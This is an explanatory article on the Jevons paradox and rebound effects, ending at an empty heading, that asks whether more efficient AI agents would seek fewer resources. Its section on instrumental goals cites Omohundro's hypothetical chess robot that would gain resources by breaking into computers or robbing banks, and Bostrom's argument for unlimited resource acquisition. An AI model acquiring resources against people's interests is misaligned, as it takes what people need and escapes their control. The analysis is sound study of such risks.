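# The Jevons paradox and whether more efficient AI agents would use fewer resources

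## What Jevons argued and how the question applies to AI agents

The Jevons paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it in total. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Economists still disagree about how often this happens. The same question arises for AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. If an agent can do the same work with a tenth of the energy, will it use less energy in total, or more? People need energy and materials too, so the answer affects how much an advanced AI would leave for them.

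### Coal and the steam engine

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country's coal would run out. A common reassurance was that engineers would learn to get more work from each ton. They had room to improve, since a good engine of the time delivered only about a sixth of the work its coal could in theory do. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons called the reassurance "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that saving fuel in industry had made Britain burn so much of it.

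Jevons starts his case with the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine pressed steam directly on the water it pumped, and wasted so much heat that it cost too much to run. "It consumed no coal," he wrote, "because its rate of consumption was too high." Thomas Newcomen then added a piston, John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of Newcomen's type of engine, and James Watt cut the waste of heat much further. Steam power became worth buying where horses, wind or water had been cheaper.

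Jevons quantified this with a table of engine "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. The old engines of 1769 raised 5.6 million pounds and Watt's engine of 1776 raised 21.6 million. By 1859 the average engine in Cornwall raised 54 million and the best 80 million. The first edition of *The Coal Question* described this as a ten- or fifteen-fold gain. In the second edition Jevons wrote "at least ten-fold" and queried the 1859 figures, which may refer to 112 pounds of coal where the earlier ones refer to 84. If so, the average engine had improved about sevenfold and the best about elevenfold.

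Jevons used the blast furnace to explain how using coal more efficiently could raise total coal consumption. Suppose furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron. Profits in the iron trade rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that together they burn more coal than before, although each burns less. Jevons conceded that this would not always happen within a single trade. Where it did not, he expected the trade's growth to stimulate other trades that also burned coal. He also pointed to machines, such as the steam plough, that were not yet worth buying but would be with a cheaper engine.

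Jevons left household coal out of the argument. Homes burned about a third of the total, and open grates sent at least four-fifths of the heat up the chimney. Jevons thought that if families economised, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations, though he was thinking partly of people putting up with smaller fires, which is not quite an efficiency gain. A family has little use for more heat once the room is warm, while an ironmaster can go on selling iron. Much of the argument about AI agents is over whether they would be more like the family or the ironmaster.

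### Rebound and backfire

Some definitions make the dispute easier to follow. Efficiency, written A, is the output obtained per unit of resource. If E is the amount of resource used, output is Q = A × E. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that disappears because behaviour changes after an efficiency gain:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If an operation uses 100 units of energy to do 100 tasks and its efficiency rises tenfold, the same tasks need only 10 units, so the expected saving is 90 units. The actual saving depends on how many tasks the operation then does.

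| Energy used afterwards | Tasks done | Energy saved | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 0% |
| 55 | 550 | 45 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 145 | 1,450 | −45 | 150% |

Economists call a rebound above 100% backfire, or the Jevons paradox. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, backfire occurs only if output grows more than tenfold. In a market, whether that happens depends largely on price elasticity, which is how strongly buyers respond to a lower price.

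The UK Energy Research Centre's *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings* gives two everyday examples of smaller rebounds. In one, a driver buys a fuel-efficient car and then drives further. In the other, a family insulates its loft and spends the savings on a holiday abroad. The driver's extra trips are direct rebound, because driving became cheaper. The family's flight burns fuel elsewhere in the economy, so a study of home heating alone would not include it.

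### What Jevons could not show

Jevons's most striking figures are for the Scottish iron industry, where coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level while total coal use rose tenfold. Output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. If coal use per ton fell to exactly a third, the formula gives a rebound of 1,450%.

That figure is not a credible measure of efficiency's effect, because it attributes all the growth in Scottish iron to cheaper smelting, including any growth that railways, shipbuilding and a larger population would have caused anyway. Even the passage that Jevons quotes on the iron trade says only that the new process caused the increase "in some part".

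To measure the effect of efficiency on coal use, Jevons would have needed to know how much coal Britain would have burned with the old engines and furnaces but the same population, trade and capital, which nobody could observe. He saw efficiency and coal use rise together and had a plausible account of how one drove the other. Causation could also have run the other way, since inventors in a country that burns a lot of coal have good reason to find ways to save it. Jevons himself remarked that whoever perfected a more economical engine would earn millions.

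Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, calls the paradox "extremely difficult to test empirically" and finds weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence that later writers have offered for it. *Rebound, Backfire, and the Jevons Paradox* reports that very few studies argue for backfire and that economists today generally deride the idea, whereas *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) treats backfire as the normal result at the scale of a whole society.

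Jevons's warning about the future of British coal is separate from his point about efficiency. Output had been growing by about 3.5% a year, which would have taken it past 2.6 billion tons a year by the 1960s, and Jevons extended the trend to show that such growth could not last. He was right, as output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tons, about half of what the trend would have given for that year. John Maynard Keynes judged in 1936 that the argument about coal consumption was "over-strained and exaggerated". Clark and Foster (2001), in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, quote that verdict but note that ecological economists still regard the point about efficiency as a pioneering insight. Their view seems fair, since a country can run into other limits or switch fuels without the blast-furnace mechanism being wrong.

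### What it means for an AI agent to want resources

Jevons wrote about ironmasters and their customers, but applying his argument to AI agents requires explaining what it means for a machine to want something. Theorists usually describe an agent by its utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what the agent prefers. For example, a chess-playing robot might score one point for every game it wins. It would choose an even chance of ten wins or none over three certain wins, because the gamble is worth five points on average. Saying that the robot "wants" electricity means only that plans that bring in more electricity score higher, which doesn't require it to feel anything.

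This model is an idealisation. Developers do not write an explicit utility function into today's chatbots and coding agents, and it is an open question how closely these systems fit the model. It is useful here for working out what a given goal would imply.

For the robot, getting electricity is an instrumental goal, which is a goal an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives filing a tax return as a human example. Most people file one because not filing would cause trouble for everything else they care about, and nobody would say that they have a "drive" to file it.

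Bostrom was objecting mildly to the vocabulary of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had brought the subject into AI a few years earlier. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) listed four drives that he expected in self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He explained in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that by a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

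The chess robot is Omohundro's own example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals of getting both, if necessary by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It also has reason to improve its search algorithms. An efficiency improvement takes resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs, so Omohundro expects agents to make such improvements early and to try to use every joule and every atom effectively. He adds that an agent should move resources between its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each. This rule covers how to divide a stock of resources, not how large a stock the agent should try to get.

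Bostrom calls the corresponding instrumental goal technological perfection, which at its simplest is the search for more efficient ways to turn an agent's inputs into outputs it values. For a software agent, that could be an algorithm that runs faster on the same hardware. For an agent that builds things, it could be a method that uses less material and energy. Bostrom adds that the agent has to judge whether a new technology's benefits justify developing and adopting it, and that what counts as better depends on the agent's final goals. For example, handloom weavers had good reason to oppose the more efficient power loom because it made their skills worthless.

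Both authors expect the same agent to seek both efficiency and more resources. Bostrom says the two goals arise for much the same reasons, since technology and resources both help an agent build things. The goals are compatible because output is A × E, so an agent that values output gains by raising either one.

But this does not yet answer the question about the tenth of the energy, because an agent might seek resources at every level of technology and still seek fewer after an improvement. Suppose it would have gathered 100 units with its old methods and stops at 60 with its new ones. It has a resource drive in Omohundro's sense in both cases, even though its demand has fallen. Bostrom goes further and argues that mature technology would give a very wide range of agents reason to acquire resources without limit, but his argument needs premises about what it takes to acquire resources and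 what they can do.

### Needing less and wanting more

An efficient agent might be expected to need fewer resources because that is close to what "efficient" means. Steunebrink et al. (2013) define an efficient machine as one that compresses its energy use, and remark that it "seems obvious" that a machine should minimise the resources it uses. An agent that checks 1,000 contracts a day, using one unit of energy for each, needs 1,000 units. If it becomes ten times as efficient, it needs 100 and has no use for the other 900. Many real jobs have a fixed demand like this, as did Jevons's households.

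The agent's goal could instead be to score a point for every contract it checks, with no upper limit. An extra unit of energy would then earn it one point before the improvement and ten after. If getting that unit meant giving up something worth five points, the agent would get it only after the improvement. Like the ironmaster, the agent would find more units worth getting because each one does more for it.

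Both arguments are valid, but they rest on different assumptions. The argument for wanting less holds the amount of work fixed, while the argument for wanting more assumes that further work stays worth doing and that more units are available. Many goals fall in between, with extra output worth something but less and less, and neither example shows whether an agent with such a goal would want more or fewer resources. Some goals fit neither pattern. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and that agent would value efficiency for its own sake.

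### People's demand for AI and an agent's own demand

Discussions of AI and the Jevons paradox often confuse three quantities. The first is the resources an AI uses per task, meaning the electricity and chip time it takes to produce one answer. The second is people's demand for AI, meaning the number of answers that people and companies ask for. Multiplying these two gives the energy that AI services consume. The third is an AI agent's own demand for resources, meaning how much it would try to obtain for its own goal if it could.

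The first two can change a great deal while the last stays at zero. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* uses computers as its example. Modern machines do about a trillion times more computation than the first ones for the same energy, but people used computers more widely instead of saving that energy. The computers themselves didn't want anything. Similarly, if a company halves the energy needed per answer and its customers then ask three times as many questions, its data centres will use 50% more energy than before. This is backfire, but it results from customers asking more questions and isn't evidence that the AI wants electricity.

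Jevons's argument therefore applies only partly to an agent's own demand. His mechanism needs profit-seeking investors, a falling price and buyers who respond to it, and a single agent pursuing its own goal has none of these. The agent's acquisition cost, meaning what it gives up to get one more unit of a resource, takes the place of the price of coal, and its utility function takes the place of buyers' demand for iron. People's demand for AI can still affect the agent's own demand, for instance if the agent earns money by selling its work and so has more to spend when people want more AI. How much of that money it would spend on energy depends on its goal.

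## Why cheaper use can raise total use

In Jevons's account of the blast furnace, coal use rises because people buy much more iron once it is cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, η, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If η is 0.2, a 1% price cut raises purchases by 0.2%. In the simplest case, direct rebound depends on η alone.

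### From efficiency to price to energy use

People usually want petrol or electricity for what energy economists call an energy service, such as miles travelled or a warm room. If Q is the amount of the service and A is efficiency, the energy needed is E = Q/A.

Efficiency also affects the price of the service. If petrol costs $4 a gallon and a car does 20 miles to the gallon, a mile costs 20 cents in fuel. At 40 miles to the gallon it costs 10 cents, although the price at the pump is the same. In general:

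price of the service = price of energy ÷ A

Now suppose A rises by 1% and the price of energy stays put. The service becomes about 1% cheaper, so people use η% more of it. Each unit of the service needs about 1% less energy. Total energy use therefore changes by (η − 1)%. Had people not changed their behaviour, they would have saved 1%, and in fact they save (1 − η)%, so:

rebound = 1 − (1 − η) ÷ 1 = η

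Direct rebound equals the price elasticity of demand, η, so backfire (a rise in total use) requires η above 1. Small and Van Dender (2005), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, derive the same result for cars. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, illustrate it with two caricatures. An "efficiency optimist" expects a 10% improvement to cut energy use by 10%, which amounts to assuming η is zero. A "lazy economist" reasons that energy costs the same as before, so people will use the same amount, which amounts to assuming η is one.

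For larger gains, if η stays constant, energy use is proportional to A raised to the power η − 1. Starting from 100 units of energy:

| η | Energy use after a 10% efficiency gain | Energy use after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 92.7 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.3 | 102.9 | 200 |

A 10% gain cuts energy use by about 7% when η is 0.2 and raises it by about 3% when η is 1.3. Rebound equals η exactly only for very small gains. With η at 0.2, the tenfold gain saves 84 of the expected 90 units, a rebound of 6.5% rather than 20%. But the line between saving and backfire stays at η = 1 whatever the size of the gain.

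### What makes demand respond

Some of the response to a lower price comes from new users. In Victorian Britain, the cost of installing gas pipes kept many poorer households from using gas light. Kerosene lamps, which were much cheaper to buy, gave these households more light from the 1860s, and coin-operated prepayment meters let them use gas in the 1890s. Some of the response also comes from new uses, such as Jevons's steam plough. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that lighting gives only a little relief from the dark until there is enough for people to work, study and socialise at night, and that people then want much more of it.

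Greater efficiency also has an income effect. A household that spends $2,000 a year on petrol and doubles its car's efficiency has $1,000 to spare if it drives as before. It may spend part of that on extra driving, which adds to direct rebound. The income effect is small for a service that takes up a small part of the budget. Lighting took up about 1% of an average British income in the early nineteenth century and 2% by around 1850, so Fouquet and Pearson attribute most of the response to people choosing more light because it had become cheaper compared with other things.

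Saturation works in the opposite direction. Once people have as much of a service as they want, making it cheaper does not increase their use, and η falls to zero. For example, a town might use at most 100 units of light a night even if light were free. With its first lamps, it can afford 1 unit of light, which takes 1 unit of fuel. With lamps ten times as efficient, it might use 50 units of light and burn 5 of fuel. After another tenfold gain, it uses 99 units of light and burns about 1 of fuel, and after a third, it uses nearly 100 and burns 0.1. Fuel use rises at first, which is backfire, but later falls below where it began. If demand has a fixed ceiling and efficiency can keep improving, energy use must eventually fall, however strong the early rebound, though new uses can raise the ceiling.

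### Driving and heating

*Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect* (Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville, 2009) reviewed estimates for household services in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and concluded that long-run direct rebound should generally be below 30%.

| Service | Studies | Best guess | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Confidence in the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
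| Driving | 17 | 10–30% | 3% | 87% | High |
| Heating homes | 9 | 10–30% | 0.6% | 60% | Medium |
| Cooling homes | 2 | 1–26% | 1% | 26% | Low |
| Other household services | 3 | under 20% | 0% | 41% | Low |

The ranges are wide partly because cause and effect are hard to separate. Someone who expects to drive a lot has good reason to buy an efficient car, so high mileage in efficient cars does not prove that efficiency caused the driving. Small and Van Dender dealt with this by using data from US states for 1966 to 2001 to estimate three relationships together, for how far adults drive, how many vehicles they own and how efficient those vehicles are.

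They found a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22.2% in the long run. The long-run figure is higher because people change their habits slowly, making only about a fifth of the eventual adjustment in a year. A simpler regression on the same data, which did not account for driving's effect on the choice of car, gave 34% for the long run. Rebound also shrank over time, with the estimates falling to 2.2% and 10.7% at the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, mostly because people had become richer. This fits the theory that as incomes rise, drivers' time becomes more valuable and fuel makes up less of the full cost of a trip.

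Other researchers' estimates vary. *The rebound effect in road transport*, a meta-analysis of 74 studies, reports averages of 10–12% in the short run and 26–29% in the long run. In *US gasoline response to vehicle fuel efficiency*, Huntington found a long-run rebound of about 20%, or 40–50% after controlling for horsepower or vehicle size. In comments on a 2018 US fuel-economy proposal, Small said that later work with colleagues had given 18% in a simple model and about 4% in two more realistic ones.

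Many estimates also infer the effect of efficiency from the effect of fuel prices. In theory, drivers should respond the same way to cheaper petrol as to a car that goes further on each gallon. But Greene's *Rebound 2007* tested US data for 1966 to 2007 and found that petrol prices affected driving, while the data did not support a direct effect of fuel efficiency. If drivers pay more attention to the price at the pump than to their cost per mile, estimates based on fuel prices overstate rebound.

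Recent US figures also show no sign of backfire. In *Increasing fuel efficiency leads to decreasing gasoline consumption* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration reports that Americans drove 1.2% more miles in 2025 than in 2024, that their vehicles' average fuel economy improved by 1.9% and that petrol use fell by about 1%. Miles driven also depend on employment and population, so these figures do not measure rebound. But even if better fuel economy had caused all the extra driving, rebound would have been only about 63%.

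Heating estimates vary at least as much. Among the studies that Sorrell and colleagues list, one of 370 Canadian households put long-run rebound at 35–60%, while another, which used thermostat settings and insulation levels from 1,188 US households, put it at 1.4–3.4%. *Energy efficiency and household behavior*, which covers 563,000 Dutch households, reports a rebound of 26.7% for homeowners and 41.3% for tenants. It also checks the result against a large subsidy programme for home improvements, and finds that rebound varies with household wealth and income.

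### Two centuries of British lighting

Lighting is the best-documented case of a service becoming thousands of times cheaper. Fouquet and Pearson collected British prices and quantities for candles, gas, kerosene and electric light, and converted them into lumen-hours, which measure the amount of light produced. A 60-watt filament bulb produces about 700 lumen-hours every hour. Each elasticity in this table is an average for the decade beginning in the year shown, and monetary values are in pounds of the year 2000.

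| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Income per person | Lumen-hours used per person | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | £1,750 | 1,100 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | £1,500 | 13,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | £250 | £3,200 | 255,000 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | £18 | £5,400 | 3.1 million | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | £17,000 | 13 million | 0.6 | 0.3 |

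Price elasticity peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s. At that value, a 10% gain in lamp efficiency would have raised the energy used for lighting by about 7%, a case of backfire. At the 2000s value of 0.6, the same gain would have cut energy use by about 4%. Income elasticity, the percentage rise in use when income rises by 1%, peaked later, in the 1880s and 1890s. Rising incomes also increased demand for light while lamps were improving, although income elasticity is not part of the rebound formula.

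The raw figures support the broad pattern without any statistical modelling. If both elasticities had been exactly one throughout the nineteenth century, falling prices and rising incomes would have raised use per person less than 60-fold, but it rose more than 200-fold. The same calculation for the twentieth century predicts a 500-fold rise, but use per person rose about 50-fold.

The price elasticity of British demand for light rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, when gas and then kerosene reached new households, and dropped below one only around 1900. It then stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 even though income per person grew fivefold, so elasticity does not always fall steadily as people get richer. By 2000, demand had become less responsive to price but was not saturated, and rebound still cancelled more than half of the expected saving.

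The estimates for individual decades are less reliable than the overall pattern. Fouquet and Pearson fitted their model to overlapping 50-year periods and averaged the results, so the figure for the 1860s draws on data from long before and after. They discarded some implausible income elasticities from the middle of the nineteenth century, and they acknowledge that the results could be artefacts of their method. Their price of light also falls both when fuel gets cheaper and when lamps improve. They assume that people respond equally to both, but Greene's data on driving cast doubt on that assumption.

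High rebound among people who are short of light also occurred after the Victorian era. Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate of 50–200% rebound for lighting in poor rural households in India in the 1990s.

### Why most estimates fall short of backfire

One reason for the low figures is saturation, as most of the households in these studies could already afford to heat their homes and drive where they needed to go. Another is that energy is often a small part of a service's full cost, which includes equipment and people's time. If fuel makes up a tenth of the full cost of a trip, a 1% gain in efficiency lowers that cost by only 0.1%. Even if people respond strongly to the full cost, with an elasticity of 2, they travel 0.2% further, and rebound is 20%. Backfire would need an elasticity above 10.

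Sorrell and colleagues describe a trial of washing machines that fits this explanation. The trial recorded how 98 households used their old machines for two months, then gave them new ones that used 48% less energy and 41% less water per wash. The households washed only 5.6% more clothes, and some of that increase came from savings on water and detergent. The value of people's time made up 80–90% of the cost of doing laundry, so lower energy costs made little difference. A technology that saves time as well as energy could have a much larger effect. *Driving the Future* (2025) examines self-driving cars for this reason, since they would free up drivers' time as well as lower the fuel cost of each mile.

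The evidence is also selective. Most of it concerns driving and heating, especially in the United States, and Sorrell and colleagues say that their conclusions do not apply outside the household. Jevons's argument was mainly about industry, where fuel can be a large part of the cost and a producer can look for new customers, so the low household figures do not refute it. They are also a poor guide to new technologies that are still gaining users. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) puts estimates for cloud computing between about 0.5 and 1.2, a range that includes values above 1, where greater efficiency raises total use.

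## Rebound across whole economies

Drivers who spend less on petrol have more to spend on other things, and if enough of them cut back, oil may become cheaper for everyone. Studies of a single service such as driving leave out these effects, which can be large. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) cites a simulation of Austrian households in which direct rebound was 8–12%, but rebound across the whole economy was 65%.

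### How a saving spreads

The simplest of these effects comes from spending the saved money on other things. Suppose a household saves $1,000 on petrol and spends it on clothes and restaurant meals. Producing these takes energy, though much less per dollar than petrol contains. If it takes a tenth as much, the new spending cancels a tenth of the energy saved.

Lower energy prices spread rebound to people who have not improved their equipment. Munyehirwe, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Energy Efficiency and Local Macro Rebound Effects*, using a government pilot project in Rwanda that subsidised efficient cooking stoves in randomly chosen villages. They found that how households without the new stoves responded to price changes on the village markets depended on local conditions. A fall in price may also be temporary. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) point out in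 *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* that energy companies may invest less when they earn less, and prices then rise again as supply shrinks.

Producers can also substitute energy for other inputs. A warehouse whose machines become cheaper to run may buy more machines and employ fewer people. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in the price of energy relative to other inputs leads producers to use about 5% more energy relative to those inputs.

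Finally, an economy that wastes less energy can produce more with the same workers and equipment. People invest part of the extra income in new buildings and machines, which need energy too. This growth effect is the main reason some economists expect backfire.

### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

In 1980 the economist Daniel Khazzoom argued that efficiency standards for household appliances might save much less energy than expected, or even increase energy use. Leonard Brookes made a similar argument about whole economies, based on growth. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) examined their claim using the standard economic model of growth and found that efficiency gains could raise energy use under "fairly reasonable conditions". He added that this was "by no means proving the postulate".

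The most important condition is the size of σ. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, gives a formula for a version of Saunders's model in which the economy makes a single product, the price of energy does not change, and the amounts of labour and capital are fixed in the short run:

short-run rebound = σ ÷ (1 − energy's share of costs)

Suppose σ is 0.7 and energy makes up 10% of costs. After a 1% gain in efficiency, producers would need 1% less energy for the same output if they changed nothing else. But useful energy is now cheaper, so they use more of it in place of other inputs, and energy use per unit of output falls by only 0.3%. Output also rises by about 0.08%. Total energy use therefore falls by about 0.22% instead of 1%, a rebound of 78%.

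In the long run the economy also builds up more capital, which raises output further. In Stern's example, where labour makes up 60% of costs, rebound then reaches about 83%. The same model gives these results for other values of σ:

| σ | Short-run rebound | Long-run rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 106% |
| 1.0 | 111% | 117% |

Substitution causes most of the rebound in this model. By itself it would give a rebound equal to σ. Growth in output adds 3 to 11 percentage points in the table's short-run results and 9 to 17 in its long-run results. It adds no more than that because energy is a small part of costs, so using it better can't raise output by much. Growth matters mainly when σ is already close to 1, where it can turn a large rebound into backfire.

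Economists do not agree on σ. Stern cites research that puts it between 0.6 and 1, a range that includes both substantial savings and backfire. Estimates for individual industries are mostly much lower. Saunders showed that backfire is consistent with ordinary growth theory, but whether the theory makes backfire likely depends on σ, which is hard to measure.

### What happens when all prices adjust

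Rebound can be different in an economy with many products and changing prices. Lemoine (2018), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, models industries that each combine energy with labour, and an energy industry that also uses both. If all prices stay fixed, rebound from a small efficiency gain in one industry equals that industry's σ. Lemoine then works out how this result changes when prices and wages adjust.

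If steelmakers become more efficient, steel gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, as in Jevons's account of the blast furnace. Lemoine finds that this effect could cause backfire by itself only if buyers switched between goods far more readily than recent economic models assume. They might do so between close substitutes, such as steel from two regions, but not between steel and haircuts. A growing steel industry also needs more workers, and the resulting adjustment in the labour market usually holds energy use down.

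The energy industry's own consumption matters more. Mining coal, refining oil and running power stations all take energy, so when other industries buy less energy, the energy industry uses less too. This can make rebound negative, meaning the economy saves more energy than the engineers expected.

For example, suppose more efficient equipment is expected to save builders 100 units of energy, but they respond by using 10 more than expected, so they buy only 90 fewer. In Lemoine's figures for the United States, changes in the energy industry multiply such savings by about 1.2, so the economy saves 108 units and rebound is −8%. Lemoine estimates negative rebound for construction, but finds backfire in the only five industries where σ is above 1, which are in electronics, metals and water transport.

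Efficiency gains in the energy industry are much more likely to backfire. If power stations need less fuel for each unit of electricity, electricity becomes cheaper for every other industry, and they all use more of it in place of other inputs. In a simple version of the model where the other industries are identical, a gain in one of them backfires only if σ is above 1. A gain in energy supply backfires if the energy industry's σ and the other industries' σ add up to 1, or even slightly less, so values of 0.5 for both would be enough.

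| Where efficiency improves in the US | Rebound with prices fixed | Rebound when prices adjust |
|---|---|---|
| All industries except energy supply | 39% | 28% |
| Energy supply | 42% | 80% |

Price changes therefore reduce rebound in most of the economy and nearly double it in energy supply. The distinction between making energy cheaper to acquire and using it more efficiently will matter again for AI agents.

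The model gives a rebound of 38% when efficiency improves in all industries at once. That is low partly because Lemoine uses low values of σ, averaging 0.33 across industries. Stern also notes that in this model a fall in demand for energy does not lower its price, so one common source of rebound is missing.

### Why the historical record does not settle the question

Energy efficiency and energy use have risen together for a long time. Brockway and colleagues report that between 1971 and 2018, world GDP grew by 3.1% a year and final energy use (the energy delivered to users) grew by 1.8%. Energy use per dollar of GDP therefore fell by about 1.2% a year, but total use more than doubled. This resembles Jevons's history of coal, and again it is unclear whether efficiency gains caused the rise in energy use, because the world economy was also growing for other reasons.

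Whether efficiency raised or lowered energy use depends on how fast GDP would have grown without it. Suppose that without efficiency gains, energy use would have grown as fast as GDP. If GDP would still have grown by 3.1% a year, efficiency prevented more than a third of the increase in energy use that would otherwise have occurred. For efficiency to have raised energy use, GDP would have had to grow by less than 1.8% a year without it, so efficiency would have had to add over 1.3 percentage points of annual growth. In Stern's long-run example, a 1% gain in efficiency raises output by only about 0.13%, so this would have taken efficiency gains of roughly 10% a year.

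That calculation counts only the value of the energy saved. New machines often save labour as well, and labour is a much larger share of costs. *Unraveling the interplay of substitution elasticities and the green energy rebound effect* (Acurio Vásconez and Pereira Henriques, 2025) extends Saunders's model to treat green and fossil energy separately, and uses figures for France. With σ set to 1, improving the efficiency of fossil energy use by 1.04% a year raises the growth of fossil energy use from 0.60% to 0.68% a year, a slight backfire. Improving labour productivity at the same rate raises that growth to 1.64%.

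When energy efficiency and labour-saving technology improve together, it is easy to credit efficiency with growth that the labour-saving technology caused. Jevons faced this problem with the steam engine, which replaced horses and workers as well as older engines. Rising energy prices can cause the opposite error. Companies respond by buying more efficient machines and also using them less, which makes efficiency appear to save more energy than it does.

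It is similarly hard to measure rebound by comparing countries. Stern describes work by Arthur van Benthem, who found that developing countries use about as much energy per dollar of income as rich countries did at the same income level, even though many of the products they buy are far more efficient than those available to rich countries then. Part of the reason may be rebound, with people buying more energy-intensive goods because efficiency has made them cheaper. But people may also want cars and air conditioning because they are richer, which is a separate effect. In a model Rob Hart built to separate the two explanations, rebound cancels half of the expected saving and rising incomes account for the rest of the gap.

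### Estimates from simulations

Most economy-wide estimates come from computer simulations. Researchers specify how households and companies respond to prices, make some part of the economy more efficient, and compare energy use with a run without the improvement. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 of these studies and found an average rebound of 58%. Another 12 studies that used other methods averaged 71%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the savings expected from better efficiency.

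The averages are only a rough guide, as Brockway and colleagues acknowledge. A simulation of Spain gave a rebound of 87% under its main assumptions, but anywhere from 15% to 230% under others. In one of the 12 other studies, estimates for individual countries ranged from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia, figures too extreme to be credible. Most of the simulations also assume that the efficiency improvement costs nothing and doesn't change the productivity of other inputs.

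A 5% efficiency gain across industry gave a rebound of about 30% in a simulation of the United Kingdom and more than 130% in one of Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so its power companies can find new customers when their costs fall, while the United Kingdom as a whole exports little. A region's rebound can exceed 100% partly because its companies take business from neighbouring regions, in which case its own energy use rises by more than the total. In a simulation of German industry, rebound was smaller for the world than for Germany alone.

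A 2018 study by Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin uses a simpler model fitted to US data for 1960 to 2011. In it, companies choose a machine's efficiency when they buy it and cannot change it afterwards. They choose more efficient machines when machinery gets cheaper or energy gets more expensive. Rausch and Schwerin compared actual history with a scenario in which the prices of energy and energy-using machinery stayed constant, so efficiency did not improve. They found a rebound of 102%.

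Stern considers this probably the most credible estimate of its kind, but also explains why it is so high. In the model, cheaper machinery raises energy use whatever the inputs, and machinery became much cheaper over the period. The 102% therefore includes the effects of both cheaper and more efficient machines, and is probably too high for the effect of efficiency alone.

### Estimates from monthly data

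Another group of studies relies less on assumptions about how people behave. *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern) introduced the method, and *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?* (Berner, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) applied it to more countries. Santetti's version lets the size of the rebound change over time.

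| Study | Countries | Period | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruns and colleagues | US | 1973–2016 | About 100% after four years |
| Berner and colleagues | France, Germany, Italy, UK, US | 2008–2019 | 78–101% after two years |
| Santetti | US | 1976–2024 | Mostly just below 100% after three years |

The researchers first predict each month's energy use, energy price and GDP from their recent values. When energy use falls by more than predicted, and changes in GDP and prices do not explain the difference, they treat the fall as an efficiency gain and its initial size as the expected saving. They then estimate how energy use changes over the following months as prices and GDP also respond. If energy use returns to where it would have been without the efficiency gain, rebound is 100%.

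Something other than prices and GDP might have caused the fall, so Berner and colleagues added data from 41 to 56 other economic series for each country, including measures of employment, trade and industrial production. This barely changed the results. But the estimates are not very precise, and the 90% confidence intervals for all five countries include a rebound of 100%. The data therefore do not show whether efficiency saved a little energy, saved none or slightly increased its use.

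Santetti found the highest rebound in the 1990s, when energy was getting cheaper and the US economy was growing quickly. In the monthly data, the central estimate for that decade rose above 100% three years after an efficiency gain. In other periods it stayed close to 100%, usually below it, which suggests that backfire depends on circumstances even within one country.

The weak point of all three studies is the assumption that an unexplained fall in energy use is an efficiency gain. Suppose an unusually warm January cuts demand for heating and the weather then returns to normal. Energy use falls and recovers, which the method would count as an efficiency gain with a rebound of 100%. Adding more economic data does not solve this, because those data do not include the weather. Santetti also removes the long-term trend from energy use before fitting the model, and departures from a trend tend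 to fade whatever caused them.

Stern, an author of two of the three studies, acknowledged in 2020 that it was easy to question whether the first, by Bruns and colleagues, had identified a real efficiency improvement. The agreement between the three studies is also weaker support than it seems, because they use the same method and two share most of their authors. They are good evidence that unexplained falls in energy use don't last, but weaker evidence about what happens after an invention, such as a better engine, improves efficiency.

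### Is backfire common?

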